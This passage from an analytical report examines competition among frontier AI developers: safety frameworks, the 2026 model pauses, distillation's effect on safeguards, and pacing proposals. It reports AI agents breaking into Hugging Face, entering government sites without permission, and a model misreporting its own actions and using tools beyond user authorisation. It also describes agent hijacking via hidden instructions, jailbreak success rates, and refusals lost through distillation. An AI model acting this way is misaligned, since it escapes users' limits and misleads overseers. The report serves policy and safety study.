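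| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | April 2025 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | August 2025 | 6 weeks |

Google said its March release was experimental and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need a separate report.

Competition can't be the whole explanation for these delays, though haste is a plausible reason. Anthropic published a long report on the day it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 in August, although both faced the same competition as Google and xAI. A report also costs very little compared with a model, so a company that publishes one three weeks late probably gave it a low priority. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release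 a new frontier model, which gives them a reason to be punctual whatever their rivals do.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Most leading developers have published a safety framework describing the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they would require if they found them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison of these documents, lists nine companies that had set thresholds for dangerous abilities. This is some of the best evidence for Amodei's "race to the top", since one company's precaution spread to its competitors before any law required it.

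The companies' promises were conditional, however. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. But when OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

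OpenAI was still using this framework in September 2026, when it rated its Astra model Critical for hacking ability. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was already rewriting it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considered the original 2023 version obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

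Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the main commitment in its safety policy, which was not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. The October 2024 version had included that commitment, along with a clause much like OpenAI's under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic now promised instead to report regularly on the risks of its models, to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it both led the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead.

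In the 2025 versions of its framework, Google DeepMind said that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers did the same. It described some of the safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them.

The reasoning behind all three conditions is sound for each company considered alone. Suppose the first unprotected model of some kind creates a 10% chance of disaster, and each further one adds a percentage point. A developer that drops its safeguards second can truthfully say it has made little difference. If four developers follow the first on that reasoning, the chance rises to 14%. The bigger loss may be that no large company is left to show customers and governments that the safeguards are affordable.

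Copying makes these conditions more likely to apply. A follower that rebuilds a leader's model without its safeguards is the kind of rival OpenAI's clause describes, and Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 suggests that this is a real possibility. Anthropic's newer condition makes its caution depend on its lead, much as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The faster followers catch up, the less often Anthropic will consider itself the leader.

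Competition clearly shaped the wording, since the companies give it as a reason, though Anthropic also cited the lack of regulation and the difficulty of proving whether a model is dangerous. A company that wants more freedom has an interest in blaming its rivals. Making a promise conditional is also different from breaking it, and OpenAI made its safeguards stricter when it changed them in 2026.

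### Models and training runs held back in 2026

The change followed an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company described what came next:

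- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.
- It put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until smaller runs had given it more evidence that the model would behave as intended.
- It extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models above a certain ability. If staff could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they were expected to pause the activity.
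- It kept a significant number of Astra's research tasks paused until they met new security standards, and moved safety research to the new systems first.

OpenAI said that meeting the standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

How much ground a developer loses by pausing depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR measured, a rival that keeps working extends its time horizon by about 9% in two weeks and 21% in a month. OpenAI lost less than this because it kept doing other research during the pause. Still, it accepted a delay while Anthropic and Google were competing hard with it. In Gan's model, a developer does this only if the delay greatly reduces the risk.

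OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, then paused training of its most advanced models again after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, for instance by entering government websites without permission. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The same day, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

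GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026). It did not always describe its own actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, using outside tools or services even when this might be dangerous.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while competing for customers. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, notes that the company had been releasing models "at breakneck speed", including two in the previous week. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news came out, at an unchanged price and with a claimed 30% increase in speed. So a close rival does not always make a developer lower its standards.

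It is debatable how much more the case shows. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and companies that gave AI agents access to their systems would soon have noticed these faults. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back, as Trout's account of frequent, visible harms predicts. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny because it had caused a public accident two months earlier, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Customers waited only weeks longer for an improvement, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

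The delays seem to be more than a single gesture. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, OpenAI says stricter requirements are slowing its releases. OpenAI benefits from looking careful, but investors and customers don't usually reward a company for being slow, and the two pauses and the cancelled release fit the claim.

OpenAI acknowledged that before the accident its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered all training and other use involving tools. A 20% surcharge gives a company in a race a good reason to leave such gaps. But OpenAI has not said that cost or competition was the reason, and it may simply have underestimated what its agents could do.

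Anthropic also held back a model in April 2026, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Many of these maintain important software, and the aim was to let them repair security flaws before attackers had a tool as good at finding them. The restriction was in Anthropic's own interest too, because a model that few people can use is harder to distil and the company had limited computing power to serve it.

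Some delays come from outside pressure rather than a company's own caution. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. We can't tell from this delay what OpenAI would have done without the request.

### How much effort goes into safety

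Individual releases can't settle whether racing draws money and people away from safety. Data on each company's safety spending over several years would help answer this, but AI companies rarely publish it, and the available numbers measure other things.

| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Computing that OpenAI promised in 2023 for research on controlling superintelligence | 20% of what it had secured by then, over four years | How much the researchers received |
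| OpenAI staff working on the long-term safety of AGI | About 30, falling to about 16 by August 2024, by a former employee's count | Staff who work on the safety of current products |
| People working on AI safety worldwide in 2025 | About 1,100, by one researcher's estimate, up from about 400 in 2022 | Many people whose work is only partly about safety |
| AI safety's share of AI research papers, 2018–2023 | About 2% | Unpublished work inside companies |
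| Computing that monitoring adds at OpenAI in 2026 | About 20% of the computing it monitors | Safety research, and all unmonitored computing |

The two 20% figures refer to different things. The first is the share of computing that OpenAI promised for research. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to it. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The second is the extra computing used to supervise models while they work, as a share of the computing being monitored. If a laboratory monitors 40 of the 100 units of computing it uses, monitoring adds 8 units, or 8% of its total.

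Leike's complaint is the most direct evidence that commercial work took resources from safety research at a leading company, but it concerns products in general rather than competition. OpenAI would have wanted computing power for ChatGPT's millions of users even without a competitor, although competition made it riskier to keep them waiting.

Worldwide, the number of people working on safety nearly tripled in the three years after 2022, while companies were racing to match ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success probably helped by drawing attention to the field. Chip sales and capital budgets show that spending on AI grew even faster over part of that period, so safety may have shrunk as a share of the total. There is too little data to confirm this, and the 5% share of computing in Gan's model is also an assumption.

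In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven companies on their preparations for extreme risks from future AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the results. Anthropic got a D and Google DeepMind a D−. The other five failed, with OpenAI scoring 0.67, Meta 0.33, xAI 0.23, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek zero.

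The three companies closest to the frontier therefore had the best scores, though these were still low. This fits the idea that followers neglect long-term safety to catch up. But the followers also differ from the leaders in age, in their founders' beliefs and in the laws they face. A company that expects to stay behind might also see less need to plan for an AGI it doesn't expect to build. Without scores from before these companies joined the race, we can't tell these explanations apart.

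Copying also takes up safety staff's time. Anthropic reported its findings on distillation alongside those on criminals and others who misuse Claude, and both kinds of work involve tracing fake accounts and suspicious requests. 吕 reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 came with a new filter against distillation as well as stronger protection against hacking. Some of this work may serve both purposes, since a system that spots thousands of linked accounts can also catch hackers. The rest protects the company's lead and leaves investigators less time to look for people planning attacks.

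## Whether safeguards carry over to the copy

Anthropic's filters and investigators can act only while people use Claude through a service Anthropic controls. A company that reproduces Claude's abilities in its own model decides how to prevent misuse of that model. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that models built through illicit distillation were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread "with many protections stripped out entirely". In October, it made the milder claim that such models had in practice lacked safeguards proportionate to their abilities.

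The first claim is about what distillation does to a model, and the second is about how followers behave. Anthropic gave no test results for either. It also has an interest in both, since it competes with these companies and used the February post to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

### What a copy leaves behind

The safeguards outside a model are the easiest to lose, because anyone can run published weights without them. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) found a filter on Moonshot's own service for its model, but none on another company's service running the same published weights. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer who publishes the weights can no longer ban users or withdraw the model.

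Developers train refusals into a model's weights, but a follower that distils the model gets only its answers. If the follower asks a million harmless programming questions, it collects almost no refusals, and the copy can match the original on every one without learning to refuse anything. This fits Anthropic's account of the campaigns to distil Claude, in which the companies mostly wanted its skills in programming, reasoning and tool use. A follower also has a reason to delete any refusals it does collect, because they don't help the copy solve problems.

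A follower that starts from someone else's open weights inherits that model's refusals. But anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, which UK AISI says is often easy, and the original developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Students with a known teacher

Nobody outside Moonshot or Alibaba knows exactly what went into their models, so the clearest evidence comes from student models whose training is public. DeepSeek made one by training Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, on R1's answers. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared this student with the original Llama, R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini. The table shows the percentage of each model's responses that were safe.

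| What the test asked for | Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3 trained on R1's answers | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things that government rules or company policies forbid | 53 | 46 | 52 | 70 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27 | 22 | 7 | 81 |
| Harmful use of a tool that runs code | 70 | 43 | 50 | 95 |
| Messages to trick someone into a scam | 4 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

The student was less safe than the original Llama on all four tests. On the first and third it was also less safe than R1, its teacher, so copying R1 can't be the whole explanation. A more likely reason is that DeepSeek gave the student no separate safety training. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), R1 had a round of training on 106,000 prompts that people had marked as safe or unsafe, but there is no record of similar training for its students.

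The original Llama also did badly, although Meta is a large, rich American company. The gap between R1 and o3-mini is therefore not explained only by the imitator having less money than the leader.

Zhou and colleagues also found that when reasoning models complied with a harmful request, their answers were more useful to the person asking. On a scale from 0 to 5, R1 scored 2.9 for skill at manipulating a scam victim, compared with 2.2 for V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. Weak refusals therefore matter more as a follower's model gets better.

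#### Training on harmless answers

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested whether distillation itself weakens refusals. They took small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that already refused most harmful requests and trained each on about 15,000 ordinary, harmless instructions, with a larger model from the same family as the teacher.

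The researchers formatted the examples either as plain text or as a chat, with hidden markers separating the user's words from the model's. For each student model, the table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the test where that model worsened most.

| Student | Before training | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | Same examples in chat format, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
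| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 12% | 30% | 40% | 23% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 16% | 19% | 51% | 53% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 18% | 18% | 31% | 32% |

These are the worst cases, since the students hardly changed on some other tests. The last column, which matters most for Anthropic's claim, shows that for Gemma and Qwen, training on the same examples without a teacher did as much damage as distillation. Much of the harm therefore came from training a safety-trained model further in any way, which a company can do without copying anyone. For Llama, the teacher did seem to make things worse.

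Plain text was safer, but the students learned less from it. With plain text, Llama's instruction-following improved about half as much as with the chat format, Qwen's about a quarter as much and Gemma's about a sixth. A follower in a hurry to catch up would probably choose the chat format.

A follower might instead try to copy the leader's refusals deliberately. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, sent 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three open models on its replies. After training, the share of new test prompts that got an unsafe answer rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen. Llama's rise, from 12.5% to 13.9%, was small enough to be chance. o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1%.

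About a third of o1-mini's replies discussed a sensitive subject carefully or explained which parts of a request were acceptable, rather than simply refusing. The students may have learned from these to engage with such subjects without learning where to stop. When Zhang and colleagues removed these replies, the damage shrank, and two of the models ended up safer than they had started. So a student model can learn to refuse from its teacher, but a follower has to choose the examples carefully and test the result. The students also got worse at school mathematics, with Llama's score falling from 70% to 63%, which gives a follower that cares mainly about ability a reason not to copy the refusals.

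All the student models in these experiments already refused some requests before distillation. A model with no safety training might learn some caution from a cautious teacher model, but these experiments don't test that case.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Teachers can also pass on traits through answers unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers also began to name cats as its favourite animal. A teacher that had learned to behave badly could pass on that behaviour in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out suspicious numbers.

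Cloud and colleagues found that this generally worked only when the teacher and the student started from the same base model. If it worked between any two models, a follower could pick up a leader's caution, or its hidden faults, from answers about programming. Their explanation is that if two models start with the same weights and training slightly changes one of them, teaching the other to imitate it on any subject tends to push the other's weights in the same direction. In a model that started with different weights, the same adjustments have a different effect.

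Claude and Kimi have different base models, so this effect probably doesn't carry traits, good or bad, from one to the other. It is more relevant when a company trains one version of its own model on another version's answers, or when two followers start from the same open weights.

The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on small open models using LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and adds a much smaller set of adjustable numbers. In one case, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to as much as 50% when the student saw the same opening instruction in the test as in training, but only to about 13% without that instruction. The effect disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights instead.

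Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using OpenAI's training service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation applies there.

### Government tests of followers' models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safety of DeepSeek's models as well as their capabilities. Its parent agency, NIST, published the results in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file so that an AI agent reading it will do something harmful. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as those based on leading American models. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests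 to get around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary praising American dominance in AI, so the agency was hardly neutral. But Zhou and colleagues, at two universities and Cisco, had found a similar gap seven months earlier using other tests. The agency ran DeepSeek's published weights itself, as TechRepublic reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Its figures therefore apply to the downloaded model, and DeepSeek's own website might do better.

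By 2026 the results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that was probably the most capable with open weights when Z.ai released it in June. CAISI found the following:

- **Hijacking.** None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. Against new attacks that CAISI generated automatically, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as the American ones.
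- **Hacking.** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. It refused none of ten longer tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks, where nobody stated a malicious purpose.
- **Biology.** It answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models.

CAISI tested the American models with their outside filters switched on and GLM-5.2 without any. The results fairly compare what users of each can get, but not the safety training inside the models, because the filters may account for much of the safety measured in the American ones.

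*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks. This was the only safeguard question the British and American institutes examined, and K3 did no better on it than GLM-5.2. Its ability limited how far it got. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network was small and had no active defenders, so a real company might be harder to break into.

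These tests support Anthropic's milder claim. Several of the most capable followers' models had weaker protection than the leaders' models, although GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking shows that this isn't true of every safeguard. The tests give less support to the claim that distillation caused the weakness. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all distilled American models, but the tests included no similar company that had built its model without distillation, for comparison.

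#### How long a leader's safeguards hold

A leader's precautions keep a dangerous ability from people who would misuse it only until a less protected model has it too. UK AISI measured this lag for hacking in July 2026. The open model GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model that Anthropic had released four months earlier on short tasks, and one released nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. At the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude and $46 with GLM-5.2.

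UK AISI cautioned that these figures don't predict how quickly open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview made in April 2026. If Anthropic was right that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos by September, the organisations with early access to Mythos had about five months to fix their software.

### Time, money or priorities

Followers' models might be less safe because the companies are in a hurry, have less to spend, or care less about this kind of safety.

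A single deadline can't explain the weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models, though the company may be rushing every release. The most secure DeepSeek model in CAISI's tests was a May 2025 update of R1, released four months after the original. That was enough time for more safety training, but the update still complied with 94% of malicious requests. V3.1, which DeepSeek released in August, was less secure than the update.

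Basic refusal training is also cheap. *STAR-1* (2025) describes a set of only 1,000 examples for making reasoning models safer, compared with 40,000 in an earlier set, and tests it on five of R1's students. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) presents safety-enhanced versions of R1 and all six of its students, produced within weeks of the originals' release. DeepSeek could have afforded the same. Other safeguards cost much more because a company needs staff to investigate misuse and computing power to run filters. But Z.ai, whose revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, made the open model that best resisted hijacking.

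Priorities probably explain more. Chinese regulations make AI companies responsible for political content, and DeepSeek seems to have worked on controlling it. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid these subjects. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party claims four times as often as American models. A company that can train a model to avoid talking about dissidents can presumably train it to refuse to help with hacking. No study has compared followers with similar budgets and schedules but different priorities, so this is an inference.

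Among the followers, Meta, xAI, Amazon and South Korea's Naver have published safety frameworks like those of the leaders. Meta's, from February 2025, included a promise not to release models it judged high-risk. The decision to release matters more for open weights than for a model behind a company's own service, because the company can't recall the weights once they are out. Z.ai promised at an international summit in May 2024 to publish a framework of its own. When it released GLM-5.2 two years later, it reported scores for programming but, CAISI notes, none for safeguards, resistance to hijacking or hacking ability.

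### Safety research on open models

Open weights also help safety researchers. UK AISI notes that some safety research, including part of its own work on transparency, requires access to a model's weights. Nief and colleagues switched their added numbers on and off at individual words to find where a model stored a preference for cats or eagles. They used open models because OpenAI's service gave them too little information. Budathoki and colleagues had to look inside their student models to find that training in the chat format had blurred the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests, because the models' answers alone could not have shown this.

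Outsiders can repair a model as well as study it, as the safer versions of R1 show, but people who want to misuse the original can still use it.

Most of these experiments used models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, far smaller and weaker than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. A company could therefore support a good deal of safety research by publishing small models and offering its most capable one only through its own service. Researchers would then depend on the company to tell them whether their findings held for the larger model.

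## Attempts to slow the race by agreement

A company or country that slows down alone achieves little while its rivals carry on, so companies and governments have looked for ways to slow down together. By December 2026 they had made several promises and signed one accord, but none of these limited how fast the industry as a whole could advance.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The oldest promise is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

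In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes more precautions when it is further ahead of the runner-up, so keeping this promise could greatly improve safety. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2. If the second developer drops out, the leader's gap grows from 0.1 to 0.4 and its safety level rises to 0.8. The third developer can undo this by catching up, because the promise binds only OpenAI.

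*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) still quoted the promise from OpenAI's website. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition, and it was competing as hard as ever in 2026. It hasn't explained why, but the wording makes it easy not to act on the promise. OpenAI itself judges whether a rival shares its values, cares enough about safety and is close to AGI, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken the promise. A rival would also find the Charter hard to enforce in court because it is a statement of principles.

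Copying creates another difficulty because the promise depends on one project being visibly ahead, and the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. When one of them has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, the others probably do too. OpenAI could then reasonably believe that it would build AGI first, in which case the promise doesn't apply.

### Amodei's proposals for pacing

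In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Dario Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. By September 2026 he had come to favour a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that current models are so informative that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

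Amodei gives two reasons for the change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

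The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei would keep American controls on chip exports to China in the meantime.

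Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments, and Amodei doesn't want Anthropic to stop on its own. In June the company had said it would support a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* adds that Anthropic also wanted a credible way for laboratories to show that they had slowed down.

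#### The 14-day wait and the six-week delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible American law on frontier AI. The law would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also impose a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance, and control the overall pace of frontier development. Amodei wants the law to let states set stricter rules and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

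Under the speed limit, a company that finishes training a model that advances the frontier would have to wait before using it in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait, which it calls an experiment, is 14 days.

The difference suggests that a company will give up much less alone than under a rule that also binds its competitors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The real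 delay would be shorter in both cases, because Anthropic can continue its research with the previous model while it waits.

Anthropic also decides which of its models advance the frontier. The pledge, as Häggström quotes it, restricts only Anthropic's own capabilities research. If Anthropic released a new model within the 14 days, a competitor could buy access and use it for the research Anthropic had postponed.

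Anthropic gave up more with its other step, which was to put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January. It used the delay of at least six weeks to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei said that no accident had prompted this. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). At the pace METR measured, a rival's time horizon would grow by about 30% in six weeks, though Anthropic, like OpenAI during its pause, kept doing other research.

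### Support, and who would gain

Amodei's September essay won immediate support from competitors. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk posted that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed as well (Trent 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in support of pacing.

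Of these responses, only Altman's included a specific commitment. People can agree in public without slowing down, as Musk's signature in 2023 had shown. But public agreement gives each company some reason to think its rivals might follow if it slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this matters when the danger is moderate and firms can end up either racing or pacing.

Critics objected that Anthropic had the most to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Trent describes pacing as a moat that protects the leader from its competitors.

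Whether a slowdown helps the leader depends on what it restricts. If every company has to cut its research by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead and has longer to profit from its position. A start-up may also find evaluators and audits harder to afford than a company of Anthropic's size would. But a waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier slows the leader while followers catch up. Anthropic's own two measures are of this kind and reduce its lead, though the 14 days may be a small delay.

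Karpf also argues that the industry shouldn't police itself. Amodei would partly agree, since both essays ask for laws. They differ more over how far to trust the companies until such laws exist, and how much Amodei should influence what the laws require.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises the more basic objection that in Anthropic's "race to the top", rivals copy both the company's safety practices and its push toward superintelligence. Amodei tries to spread good practices by asking recruits who came because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. He admits that this works better for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz believes the practices fall far short of what superintelligence requires. If so, the benefit of spreading them does not justify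 speeding up the field. Amodei also says that the strategy works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for leading.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and says that Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia also took part in the meeting.

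The accord describes four layers of oversight for frontier models. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists measures including internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and supervision by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions protection against AI systems unintentionally gaining access to other systems, as had happened at Hugging Face. Trump also planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety.

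*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies' obligations are only "morally binding", so a company that ignores them faces no penalty, although an auditor might find out and the breach could embarrass it. The accord does not limit the speed of AI development. At the same meeting, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres, which will give the companies more computing power for research.

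The accord could still lead to stronger measures. To regulate an industry, a government needs to know what the companies are doing and needs people who can check it, and audits would help with both. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering binding rules based on the accord. Even those rules would not cover followers in other countries or anyone who fine-tunes a signatory's open-weight model.

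### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could reveal some of the progress companies make before they release anything. Amodei compares them to the officials banking regulators station inside large banks.

Anthropic said in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR employees this kind of access. Constantin reports that the arrangement includes desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish findings. Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described its own version in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

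The evaluators at METR found that AI development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as a year earlier, which the company's rivals could otherwise only have guessed. The finding became public in early November, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted it with Amodei's call to slow down. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the speed-up had built up over the previous year and Amodei cited it as a reason for pacing. But if Anthropic had promised in September to slow down and hadn't done so, outsiders might have learned it from this finding.

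Laboratories' fear of being copied limits what evaluators can publish. A report detailed enough to prove that a laboratory had stopped a line of research might also show competitors how that research worked. Some facts would reveal less, such as the date a training run began or the share of computing power that goes to capability research. METR could also work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and, in principle, confirm to each that the other was keeping to a limit without passing on any methods. The two companies currently have no shared limit for it to check.

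Bank supervisors can punish or close a bank, but embedded evaluators depend on access that AI companies grant voluntarily. This is partly why Amodei wants governments to require all frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators.

### Competition law

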